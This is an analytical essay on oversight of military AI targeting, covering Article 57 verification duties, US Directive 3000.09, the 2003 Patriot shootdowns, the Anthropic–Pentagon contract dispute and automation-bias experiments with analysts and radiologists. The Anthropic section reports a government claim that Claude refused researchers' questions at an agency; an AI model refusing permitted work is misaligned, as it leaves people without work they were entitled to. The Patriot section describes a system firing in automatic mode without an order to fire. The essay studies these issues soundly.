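The law of armed conflict already sets a limit for the last military rows, whatever software a force uses. Article 57 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective. They must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes clear that the target is not one. If they doubt whether a person is a civilian, they must treat that person as one, and a similar presumption protects homes, schools and places of worship. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but the International Committee of the Red Cross regards the duty to verify as customary law, which binds every state, and American military rules also require feasible precautions.

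The duty falls on people, so an officer can't fulfil it just by pointing to a confidence score. But the treaty sets no minimum probability or length of time for a check, and it was written long before the question arose of whether a detector's output counts towards verification. Many states read "feasible" as whatever is practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones.

On that reading, better tools make the duty more demanding. If a drone can be overhead in ten minutes, an officer will find it harder to excuse skipping the second look. Time pressure makes the duty less demanding, but a force can create that pressure itself. A staff that hits 340 targets a day, the American average in Iran, may have only minutes for each. If it was free to choose fewer targets, it could hardly call a longer check infeasible, though the treaty doesn't settle this.

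### American policy

The main American policy on autonomy is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, although software may find, identify and prioritize them and time the shot.

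Under these definitions, an operator can select a target by choosing a particular formation of tanks, but not by specifying a class such as "any T-72". A weapon sent to destroy any T-72 it finds therefore counts as autonomous.

Most autonomous weapons need the approval of three senior officials before development, before they enter service, and again if their algorithms, targets or surroundings change substantially. Systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against very fast or very numerous attacks are exempt from this review if an operator supervises them and they target equipment rather than people. The deputy secretary can also waive the review for urgent military need. The directive mainly determines who must approve a weapon and doesn't ban any type outright.

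The directive does not apply to unarmed platforms or to systems that are not weapon systems, so it probably doesn't cover a detector that only adds items to an analyst's queue, even if a strike follows an hour later. A lawyer could argue that software supplying data to a weapon is part of the weapon system. But even then, the directive doesn't specify what an operator must know before selecting a target, so clicking "Accept" might satisfy it.

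Human Rights Watch (2023) criticises the department for leaving the phrase about human judgment as ambiguous as it was in 2012. CNAS (2023), a Washington research institute, notes that the phrase has been central to the American position at the United Nations, so changing it would have been significant. American diplomats have defended its flexibility by arguing that the right level of judgment varies between weapons and situations. This is a good argument against a single rule for everything, but a weaker one against setting a written level for each weapon. The directive is also vague about errors. It requires designers to reduce them to "acceptable levels" without giving a figure or identifying who must find those levels acceptable.

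The directive binds only the Defense Department. Harvard Law School's Human Rights Clinic notes that it does not cover the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad, and that no government-wide policy covers autonomous weapons in policing or border control.

These rules may soon change. President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 on 5 June 2026. Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement* (2026) reports that it gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered a yearly review. The deadline fell on 3 September, and no replacement appears to be public. Associated Press' *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes the memorandum as calling for AI systems "that respect the chain of command and operational authorities". That wording makes clear whose orders a system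 should follow, but a system could still respect the chain of command if a commander let it nominate targets alone.

Two other documents push towards more automation. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 told officials to write "any lawful use" into AI contracts, and it treated moving too slowly as a greater risk than fielding imperfect systems. The April targeting doctrine, which NDTV describes, goes further, saying that future wars "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". It also warns against over-reliance on AI without human oversight and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but doesn't supply them. Asked about the doctrine, a Pentagon official described present practice, saying that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. Neither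 document specifies which decisions are critical, so it is unclear whether nominating a target is one of them.

### International rules and the EU AI Act

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, covers military AI in general, including image detectors. More than 50 states have endorsed it. They agree, among other things, to have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses, to train users against automation bias and to keep the ability to switch systems off. The declaration is not legally binding, and each state decides which uses are high-consequence and how much care is appropriate.

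The UN talks are narrower, covering only lethal autonomous weapons. Government experts have held them in Geneva since 2017 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The experts are now meant to agree on elements of a possible instrument and report to the convention's review conference in November 2026. They work by consensus, so a single state can block a result. UN Secretary-General António Guterres wants a ban and has called such weapons "morally repugnant". Many campaigners want states to guarantee "meaningful human control", which they regard as a stronger safeguard than the American phrase, though it needs a definition just as much. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, raises the more basic problem that people cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. Even a successful treaty might not affect most of the permissions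 table, since a detector that alerts an analyst is not a weapon under most definitions.

The European Union's AI Act is more detailed but excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A company that sells the same detector to an army and a border service would therefore have to meet the Act's requirements only for the border service. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes some systems for detecting people at borders and for deciding where to send fire crews first, so parts of civilian aerial search may fall under Article 14 once the duties for high-risk systems apply.

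Article 14 requires providers, the companies that develop such systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Providers must also enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. Deployers, the organisations that use the system, must assign oversight to competent people. Laux and Ruschemeier find this division awkward because automation bias also depends on the individual and the organisation, which providers don't control. For example, a provider can put a warning on the screen but can't stop a border service from giving one officer 600 detections a shift.

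They also doubt that regulators could enforce the duty. To prove that an officer relied too much on a detector, a regulator would have to know the right answer for each decision, and often nobody does. Seeded test images would give at least a sample of decisions with known answers, but the Act leaves such details to technical standards and the organisations themselves.

### The argument from speed

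Supporters of more automation have a serious case, based mostly on speed. CSIS reports that the 18th Airborne Corps, using the Maven Smart System with about 20 people, matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded American forces in the Iran war, said that AI helps leaders decide "faster than the enemy can react" (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). A mobile launcher that fires and drives away within minutes will be gone before a slow staff can approve a strike, and the people its missile kills matter as much as those killed in a mistaken strike.

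The Pentagon now wants commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a counter-drone system, according to a September 2026 memo described in ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. This is sensible, but weighing the two risks doesn't always favour speed, and the rule for acting can show when it does.

Let q be the chance that a real threat escapes or does its harm while somebody checks. With the probability p, benefit B and harm C from the rule for acting, acting at once gains pB − (1 − p)C on average. If the check always gives the right answer, checking first gains p(1 − q)B, because the force still stops the real threats that remain and never acts on a false one. Checking first is therefore better if

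q < (1 − p)C ÷ (pB)

Suppose p is 90 per cent and C is five times B. The right-hand side is then 0.5 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.56, so checking is better unless the chance of losing the threat during the check, q, is more than 56 per cent. An analyst has plenty of time for a ten-minute check if a launcher crew needs an hour to pack up, but not if a missile is 40 seconds from a barracks, because q is then nearly 1.

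At the 12 per cent precision of the higher threshold, the right-hand side is about 37. Since q can't be greater than 1, no amount of urgency justifies acting on such a detection without a check. Speed is a good reason to skip a check only when the detection is already very likely to be right. (Real checks are imperfect and cost effort, so they are worth somewhat less than the formula implies.)

Many targets, such as factories, don't move, so there is time to verify them before a strike. Klare gives the White House's count of the first 38 days of the Iran war, which includes 1,450 targets in Iran's industrial base. Other parts of the process also save time. If satellite images now arrive as fast as Stanley says, staff could spend ten more minutes on verification and still finish much earlier than before. Commanders may prefer to use the time saved on more targets, but the technology doesn't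 require that. Klare quotes Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a London research institute, who worries that approval could become "a mere formality". The figures on speed don't resolve her concern, since they don't measure accuracy.

The case for automatic action is strongest in missile defence. Several missiles may arrive together, leaving a crew no time to discuss each one. They are also easier to recognise than a truck in a town, since very few civilian objects fly like a ballistic missile. For these reasons, the table allows automatic interception and the American directive exempts supervised defences from senior review.

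The third argument is that people make terrible mistakes on their own and, unlike software, are affected by fatigue and fear. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's computer had recorded the aircraft climbing, as an airliner would, while members of the crew reported it descending towards them. A machine that could have overruled the crew might have saved everyone on the flight.

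All this supports letting software stop strikes, but not start them. According to NDTV, several targeting experts hope for an automatic check that would compare each target with public sources such as Google Maps and flag anomalies for a person to review. Such a check might have helped at Minab, where an Iranian school stood beside a naval base. A false alarm usually only causes a delay, so even a fairly inaccurate program could be allowed to suspend a target's nomination without asking. It needs much stronger evidence to nominate a target. The exception is again an incoming missile, where a mistaken pause can also kill people.

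Every copy of a detector makes the same mistakes, whereas analysts who misread a picture often misread it in different ways, and one of them may notice. If the software acts on its own, it can repeat a mistake across a whole region before the first report of damage arrives.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot, an American air-defence system, tracks flying objects by radar and uses software to classify them by how they fly. It works from radar tracks instead of pictures, but follows the same steps of detecting, classifying, deciding and firing. It shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

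The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 23 March. Both crew members died. The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry found that the software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The transponder that should have identified the Tornado as friendly had probably failed. The criteria for recognising such missiles were broad and did not reflect the particular threat from Iraq. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. They had been trained to react quickly and trust the system, and they fired. The inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its course changed.

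On 2 April another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who worked on the original Directive 3000.09, recounts the case in *Army of None* (2018). The software had reported an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. The commander ordered the launchers made ready but did not order anyone to fire. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired a missile once the launchers were ready.

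The first shot needed human approval and the second did not, but the result was the same. The crew's approval of the first shot added little protection because they had only a minute to decide, no working transponder signal, and a screen that showed an incoming missile. In the second case, "make ready" had in effect become permission to fire. A crew needs to know which of its ordinary actions will remove the last obstacle to a launch, and it is safest if that action has no other purpose.

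Errors were likely because friendly flights far outnumbered enemy missiles. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the campaign, and Patriot units engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, or roughly 4,600 friendly flights for each missile. If the software had mistaken only one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would have reported about four false missiles in addition to the nine real ones. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, judged in 2005 that Patriot had performed well against the real missiles but was too automatic, and recommended giving its operators more control.

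Automatic interception may still have saved more lives than it took. But the shootdowns expose a weakness in any table that gives different permissions to different classes. Crews had more time and stricter rules for aircraft than for missiles, so when the software classified an aircraft as a missile, the looser rules applied. The same can happen when an image detector labels a truck as a "mobile launcher", if a force allows quicker action against launchers than against trucks. Testers should therefore measure how often harmless objects end up in the classes with the loosest permissions, because an average false-alarm rate can hide those errors.

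### Anthropic, the Pentagon and who sets the limits

In 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over whether the company that makes a model may set its own limits on the model's use. Anthropic supplied its language model Claude to the Maven Smart System. When the contract was renegotiated, the Pentagon demanded permission for "any lawful use", and Anthropic refused to drop its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that the technology was not yet reliable enough for such weapons and that people should make the final decision to use force. Hegseth held that the company must allow every use the Pentagon considered lawful.

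In March 2026 Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, which allowed the Pentagon to exclude its products from defence contracts. Anthropic sued in two courts. In August a federal judge in California ruled for the company and called the designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one.

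The difference lay mainly in the laws. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the first law concerns sabotage by an "adversary", whereas the second covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a system. The appeals court therefore didn't require hostile intent, though the dissenting judge thought the second law required malicious intent too. The court also found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's public advocacy. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the government presented evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and said that a refusal during an operation could lead to deaths. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation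 Upheld* (2026) reported in mid-November that Anthropic had challenged the ruling.

The June memorandum adopts the Pentagon's position. It requires agencies to ensure that nobody, "commercial or otherwise", can disable or modify a military AI system without prior approval, according to the White House, as quoted in *Trump signs ‘historic directive’ on AI in National Security Enterprise* (Gokmen, 2026). The requirement makes sense because commanders cannot plan around a model that unexpectedly refuses in the middle of an operation, as they can around a written limit. Officials also answer to courts and voters for how they use force, in a way that companies do not.

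Anthropic also has good reason for its position, since a developer often knows more than its customer about how its model fails. "Any lawful use" relies on laws that leave much of the limit undefined, as the sections above show. The Pentagon can also rewrite its directive, so a contract may be the only limit that doesn't depend on the department's current policy. But one company's contract doesn't bind other suppliers. CSIS reports that OpenAI, Google and SpaceX have agreed to supply models for classified networks, so the Pentagon can probably replace a supplier more easily than Anthropic can prevent a use.

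The dispute also covered only a small part of the table. Claude is a language model and does not draw the boxes on Maven's images, but Klare writes that commanders could use it with Maven to list targets and rank them by strategic importance. Both sides had accepted that use, even though a ranking can determine which targets get a careful look.

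## How AI labels sway analysts, and how to show them

Under the permissions in the previous section, a detector may label objects by itself if each label is marked "unverified" and any analyst can reject it. This depends on analysts rejecting incorrect labels. In experiments they often don't, and experts also make this mistake, though usually less often than beginners.

### What a label does to a judgement

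An analyst who reads the AI label "military truck" before studying the picture may see a bulge under the tarpaulin as a weapon, when without the label it might have looked like hay. Psychologists call this anchoring, the tendency of people's judgements to stay too close to the starting point they were given.

A simple model treats the final judgement as a weighted average:

final estimate = (1 − w) × own estimate + w × machine's estimate

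Here w is the weight the analyst gives to the machine's estimate. Suppose that without the AI label, an analyst would put the chance that the truck is military at 20 per cent, the screen shows 87 per cent, and w is 0.4. The analyst's final estimate is then about 47 per cent.

Whether 0.4 is too much depends on how accurate the detector is. In automation bias, w is higher than the detector's accuracy warrants, and in algorithm aversion it is lower. To diagnose either one, a supervisor needs to know how often the analysts and the detector are each right, not just how often they agree.

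In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Aubreville (2026) fitted a model of this kind to the answers of 28 pathology experts. The experts estimated the share of tumour cells in images, once alone and once with AI advice. The advice pulled their estimates towards it and improved their results overall, but wrong advice also overturned correct judgements at a rate of 7 per cent. Experts who felt more confident while using the AI relied on it more, so an analyst's confidence in a labelled image is poor evidence that they checked it carefully.

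An analyst can make three mistakes with a labelled image. They can accept a false detection and report a farmer's truck as military. They can overlook a launcher under netting because the detector drew no box around it. They can also reject a correct detection, perhaps because the last fifty were wrong. A warning to doubt every box might lead analysts to accept fewer false detections, but they would probably reject more correct ones too, and they would be no more likely to find a launcher the detector missed.

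### Telling friendly aircraft from enemy ones

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied how advice affects people's judgements in a military task. They surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by their features, and practised on five pictures with feedback. They then judged ten more pictures, with some of the features hidden and seven or ten seconds for each picture.

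After most answers, participants saw a recommendation from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could keep or change their answer. The researchers made the recommendation right or wrong at random. They also varied whether they described the adviser as having "undergone extensive testing and training" or as still going through it.

Participants changed 23 per cent of the answers they were free to change. Random advice contradicts a first answer about half the time, so if participants changed their answers only when the advice contradicted them, they did so in nearly half of those cases.

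That may not be the severe automation bias it sounds like. Participants got an average of 2.65 of the five practice pictures right, and guessing would have given 2.5. Someone who does barely better than chance has good reason to follow an extensively tested adviser. The advice was no better than chance either, but participants had no way of knowing that.

Participants who got every practice picture right changed 18 per cent of their answers after AI advice, compared with more than 25 per cent for those who got none right. The estimated chance of changing an answer was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those with a little more, and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn's explanation is that a little knowledge makes people overconfident about a technology, while learning more shows them its limits.

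The curve fits that explanation, but people who change fewer answers don't necessarily judge better. Among participants who had done badly in practice, the share of changes that corrected a mistake rose from about 50 per cent to nearly 70 per cent as their background in AI increased. This is better evidence that knowledge of AI helps, although people who know more about AI may differ in other ways too.

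### The West Point cadets

A survey of the public may be a poor guide to how soldiers behave, so Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the academy that trains US Army officers. They compared the cadets with 702 participants from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They measured mistakes using the AI advice in the five easier rounds, where participants could check it against a guide to the aircraft.

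Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of these rounds, and the public in 9.0 per cent. These figures understate the problem because about half the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, cadets followed it about 8 per cent of the time and the public about 18 per cent, after adjustment for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

An 8 per cent rate would still be far too high for the detector in the main example. An analyst who accepted 8 per cent of its 1,000 or so false detections a week would report about 80 harmless objects as threats and at most 18 real ones, so at least four out of five reports would be wrong. At the higher threshold, the analyst would accept 8 of the 100 false detections and at most 14 real ones, so at most 64 per cent of reports would be right, still far below the 98 per cent bar for a strike. The survey rate may not apply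 to real analysts, but when most labels are false, accepting even a small share of the false ones can make many of the reports wrong.

Kahn and colleagues conclude that cadets' trust in the advice was better calibrated than the public's, meaning closer to the trust it deserved. Part of their evidence is that cadets changed 8.5 per cent of their answers when the adviser was described as extensively tested and 4.6 per cent when it was not, while the public hardly distinguished between the two. (These rates come from the paper's text; its tables give higher overall rates, 14 per cent for cadets and 23 per cent for the public, without explaining the difference.) Paying attention to testing is sensible, but it leaves people open to false claims about testing. In the experiment, advice with "extensive testing" was no more accurate than the rest. Analysts who have learned to respect testing could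 be especially easy to mislead with an accreditation badge based on tests in another climate.

The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice at nearly the same rate, in 44.4 per cent of all rounds for cadets and 45.1 per cent for the public. These rates appear to include people whose first answer already matched the advice, so they may not show that cadets are as prone to algorithm aversion as the public. Roughly 258 of the cadets' 516 rounds had correct advice, and Kahn and colleagues count 229 of them as rejections. But cadets had identified 77 per cent of the practice pictures correctly, so their first answer was probably already right in most of those rounds.

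The published totals allow a rough estimate of how often people corrected their mistakes after receiving correct advice. If cadets' first answers were as accurate as in practice, they were initially wrong in about 59 of the rounds with correct advice, and they corrected about half of those mistakes. The same calculation suggests that the public corrected only about a fifth. Cadets may therefore have been better at accepting correct advice as well as at resisting wrong advice, although their accuracy under time pressure could have differed from their practice scores.

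It is unclear why the cadets did better than the public. West Point teaches them about AI and military decisions, and Kahn and colleagues think this helped but say they can't prove it. Among otherwise similar people, neither practice scores nor background in AI predicted who would follow wrong advice. The cadets were also volunteers, 236 of the 529 invited, who received a tiny amount of course credit. They answered in 2025 and the public in 2022, and many people gained experience with chatbots in between. The public sample came from nine countries and had twice the share of women that the cadet sample did.

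The task was also much simpler than an analyst's work. Participants chose between two answers, finished the whole survey in a median of 12 minutes, and faced no consequences. They were always shown an aircraft, so the experiment couldn't measure what people overlook when a machine marks nothing. Professional analysts, who have years of practice and may see thousands of detections from the same software, could do better or worse than cadets.

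### Radiologists with deliberately wrong labels

Experiments in radiology come closer to an analyst's job, because radiologists search images for a living and use software that marks suspicious places. Researchers can also usually establish the right answer from a biopsy or later scans.

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and rate each one on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists saw a suggested rating for each mammogram and believed it came from an AI system, but the researchers had chosen it. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

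*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes a smaller experiment, in which nine readers judged scans of blood vessels in the brain from 20 cases, with and without AI marks. The table gives the results of both experiments by level of experience. Its last two columns show how often readers rated a scan as unremarkable when the AI had falsely marked an aneurysm on it.

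| Readers' experience | Mammograms rated correctly, right suggestion | Mammograms rated correctly, wrong suggestion | Falsely marked brain scans rated unremarkable, AI marks hidden | Falsely marked brain scans rated unremarkable, AI marks visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

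Even very experienced radiologists got more than half of the mammograms wrong when the AI's suggestion was wrong. The mammogram figures compare right suggestions with wrong ones, so the gap in accuracy includes both the help from right suggestions and the harm from wrong ones. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, also cautions against applying these figures directly to practice, because the AI was simulated.

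In the brain scans, false marks had no effect on the very experienced readers. That is encouraging, but each experience group contributed only 30 readings of these scans. Another simulation, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, had a similar result. Misleading AI nearly halved the accuracy of junior radiology residents on cancer cases, while accuracy held steady among residents who had completed a breast imaging rotation.

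Other recent work is less reassuring about experts. In *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation*, Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues gave six breast radiologists 200 mammograms and shifted 30 per cent of the AI's ratings by one category to create plausible errors. When the AI's rating appeared first, the radiologists followed 36.1 per cent of the altered ratings. The rate was 41.7 per cent for the least experienced and 30 per cent for the most experienced, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*.

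The experiments measured different things, so averaging their rates would be wrong. But they all show that plausible wrong labels mislead some professionals, and that experience usually reduces the problem without reliably removing it.

### Missing what the machine did not mark

A detector also influences analysts when it marks nothing. *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) tested this with ten readers from Britain's breast-screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. They read 60 cases without AI, then read them again six weeks later with software that marked suspicious regions. An eye tracker recorded where they looked.

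In 14 of the cases, the software had missed a cancer. The median reader found 71 per cent of these cancers without the software, but only 39 per cent with it. Readers using the software also fixed their gaze on fewer points per second, 0.44 instead of 0.47. According to *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026), Taib and colleagues infer that readers searched less thoroughly when the software left the cancer unmarked. That probably explains part of the loss, but a 6 per cent drop in the rate of fixations seems too small to explain all of it. Some readers may have looked at the right place and assumed it was harmless because the software had not marked it.

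False marks did no such damage. In 14 cases where the software had marked something harmless, the share that readers correctly cleared rose from 21 to 39 per cent. One possible reason is that a mark gives people a place to inspect, whereas a rating like those in Dratsch's experiment gives them a conclusion. If so, a plain box would be safer than one labelled "military truck". The two experiments differ in too many other ways to settle this, and all the readers used the software in the second round, after seeing the cases once.

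The result for cancers the AI missed matters most for aerial imagery. In the main example, a move to new terrain cut the detector's recall to 60 per cent, so it missed 8 of the 20 threats. If analysts searched the whole image and were affected as much as Taib's readers, they would find about three of those eight instead of six. Analysts who open only the detections in their queue would find none.

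The marks are still worth keeping. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025) describes another eye-tracking study in which AI improved breast cancer detection and directed radiologists' attention to suspicious areas. The study involved 12 radiologists and 150 mammograms, and reading took about 30 seconds with or without the AI (Diagnostic Imaging, 2025). The software helps when it marks the right places, so analysts need both the marks and some protected time to search outside them.

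### Rejecting a machine that is right

People who have used bad software may distrust better software later. In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions*, a senior radiologist notes that many colleagues had bad experiences with older detection programs, which could prejudice them against AI. The soldiers who disconnected Maven in Somalia had good reason to, but they might be slow to trust a much improved version.

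Some distrust of AI is useful, but readers who are more sceptical of AI than of a colleague can still get worse results with AI. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* compared how radiologists treated a first opinion from AI and one from a colleague. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if that opinion came from AI. But the radiologists also dismissed a few cancers that the AI had correctly marked. Their final accuracy was 80.8 per cent with AI as the first reader and 85.0 per cent with a colleague, because the AI raised more false alarms.

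The best-known military example is the USS Vincennes, the cruiser from the previous section that shot down an Iranian airliner. Kahn and colleagues use it to argue that algorithm aversion can be as harmful as automation bias. In their account, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

The US Navy's inquiry gave a less clear-cut account. Aegis had recorded a civilian transponder code and the aircraft's climb, but no display labelled the aircraft an airliner, so the crew had no such label to overrule. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and a crew member had identified the aircraft as an F-14 fighter. Some of the crew reported that it was descending. To see that it was climbing, they would have had to compare successive altitude readings themselves.

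The crew trusted a human report over correct data from the machine, so the case loosely fits algorithm aversion. It is at least as good an example of anchoring, though the wrong label came from a colleague rather than the machine. More trust in Aegis might have saved the airliner, but so might an arrow on the screen showing that the plane was climbing. Officers who want analysts to use a machine's evidence should ensure that a tired or frightened person can read it at a glance.

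### From mammograms to aerial images

Radiologists and imagery analysts both search many similar pictures for something rare, using software that marks likely places. Anchoring therefore probably affects both professions, though the size of the effect is unlikely to be the same. Even within medicine, *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for ultrasound operators, treats the results of the wrong-advice experiments as extrapolations because nobody had repeated them with ultrasound.

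Two differences suggest that analysts could be more vulnerable than radiologists. A radiologist often learns later whether a patient had cancer, but an analyst may never learn what was in a truck, and so has less chance to discover that the software is unreliable. Enemy units also disguise themselves, unlike tumours, and a decoy may fool the detector and the analyst in the same way.

Another difference works in the opposite direction. In Dratsch's main set of mammograms and in Pesapane's experiment, about 70 per cent of the suggestions were correct. In the main example, 98 of every 100 detections are false, so an analyst would soon learn to dismiss detections and might dismiss the real ones too. Automation bias is a greater danger where threats are common and most detections are correct, as in a large tank battle in the open.

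Analysts may therefore trust a better detector too much. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. In an editorial that Hall quotes, the radiologist Paola Clauser warns that even experienced image readers who are used to good software may not notice a change after an update. An analyst who has worked with a good detector all summer could keep trusting it after engineers retrain it for winter.

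### Judging the image before seeing the label

The evidence that analysts can avoid anchoring by judging the bare image first is weak. When radiologists in Pesapane's experiment made their own reading before seeing the AI's rating, they still changed a correct reading to match a wrong rating in 33.9 per cent of the altered cases. When the rating appeared first, they followed it in 36.1 per cent, a difference of four cases in 180. The 36.1 per cent may also include mistakes the radiologists would have made unaided, so judging first may not have helped at all.

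Pesapane's team nevertheless suggests an unaided first reading, with a written record of it. The record is useful even if the order makes little difference. A supervisor can compare an analyst's answers before and after seeing the label, and count how often the analyst changed a correct answer to a wrong one or corrected a mistake. Without the first answer, the supervisor cannot tell automation bias from an ordinary error.

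The method can backfire because people also anchor on their own first answer. In the aircraft experiments, participants saw a reminder of their first answer when the advice arrived, and members of the public corrected only about a fifth of their mistakes, by the rough estimate above. Analysts may be especially reluctant to change an answer if they think a supervisor will count the change against them.

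It is also slow. The main example has 1,018 detections a week, which take about 17 hours to review at one minute each. Spending twenty seconds on each bare image first would add more than five and a half hours. It would be faster for one analyst to go through the labelled detections quickly and pass only those worth pursuing to a colleague, who sees the images without the labels. If there are 50 of these and each takes two minutes, the colleague needs 100 minutes.

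Even with the label removed, if every picture the colleague receives has a truck in the middle, the colleague knows that someone found the truck suspicious. Mixing in an equal number of pictures that the detector left unmarked would hide this and might occasionally turn up a threat the detector missed, but it would take another 100 minutes.

### Scores and alternative labels

Reading a confidence score takes about a second, but recalibrating it for each new set of conditions takes much more work. The cadets' answers suggest that information about an adviser's quality affects how much people rely on that adviser, but that experiment used a written description rather than a number. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, a paper on visual search, also notes that people's over-reliance on marking software depends on what they hear about it and how it presents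 its marks.

Medical researchers are trying to show clinicians when an AI's reading is unreliable. *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes one such system for mammograms. It caught 93 per cent of cancers (its sensitivity), but this figure doesn't show whether radiologists resisted wrong advice more often. A warning may also do little good. The ultrasound review cites research on chest X-rays in which clinicians followed incorrect advice even when they knew the system was unreliable.

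Showing a wrong score is worse than showing none. The truck had only about a 0.13 per cent chance of being military at the region's base rate, yet its score of 0.87 looked persuasive. Unless someone has checked the scores for the current conditions, it is safer to hide them and show a count, such as "of the last 200 detections of this kind here that people verified, 4 were real". However, analysts can still guess a detection's score from its place in the queue if the queue runs from the highest score to the lowest. Shuffling the detections within each batch prevents this.

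A screen could also show alternatives, such as "military truck, civilian lorry or fuel tanker". This could weaken the anchor by reminding analysts that other answers are possible, though nobody seems to have tested it properly on imagery analysts. A short list takes only a few seconds to read, but extra marks on the image itself would probably take longer. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that in Taib's experiment, cases with four or more marks took 34 seconds to read and those with none took 25. The cases with many marks may also have been harder, though.

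A list of alternative labels misleads analysts when the right one is missing. If the object is a mobile clinic and the detector has no class for it, the analyst may pick the most likely of three wrong labels. The screen should therefore always offer "none of these" and "cannot tell", and choosing either should take no more clicks than accepting the top label.

### Explanations and stated reasons

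Showing explanations produced the strongest result of any display choice. When Pesapane's radiologists also saw heatmaps, which colour the parts of an image that most influenced the AI, they followed 17.8 per cent of the altered ratings shown first, down from 36.1 per cent without heatmaps. They changed a correct first reading in 17.2 per cent of cases, down from 33.9 per cent. The least experienced readers improved the most.

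There are two reasons for caution. The three rounds were at least a month apart, but the radiologists apparently all used the heatmaps in the last one, so familiarity with the images may have helped them. The researchers had also altered the AI's ratings by hand, and if the heatmaps came from the unaltered AI, they may have clashed with the false ratings and revealed the errors. When a real detector makes a mistake, its label and heatmap come from the same faulty calculation, so they are more likely to agree.

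A heatmap would be most useful for catching crude errors. If it is brightest over a shadow beside the object, the analyst has good reason to doubt the label. It would help much less with the truck, because the colours would cover the vehicle whether it belonged to an army or a farmer. They could also make a weak label look well founded. Kahn and colleagues cite research suggesting that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. Spending ten seconds on each heatmap would take nearly three hours a week in the main example, so analysts might open one only when they are inclined to accept a detection.

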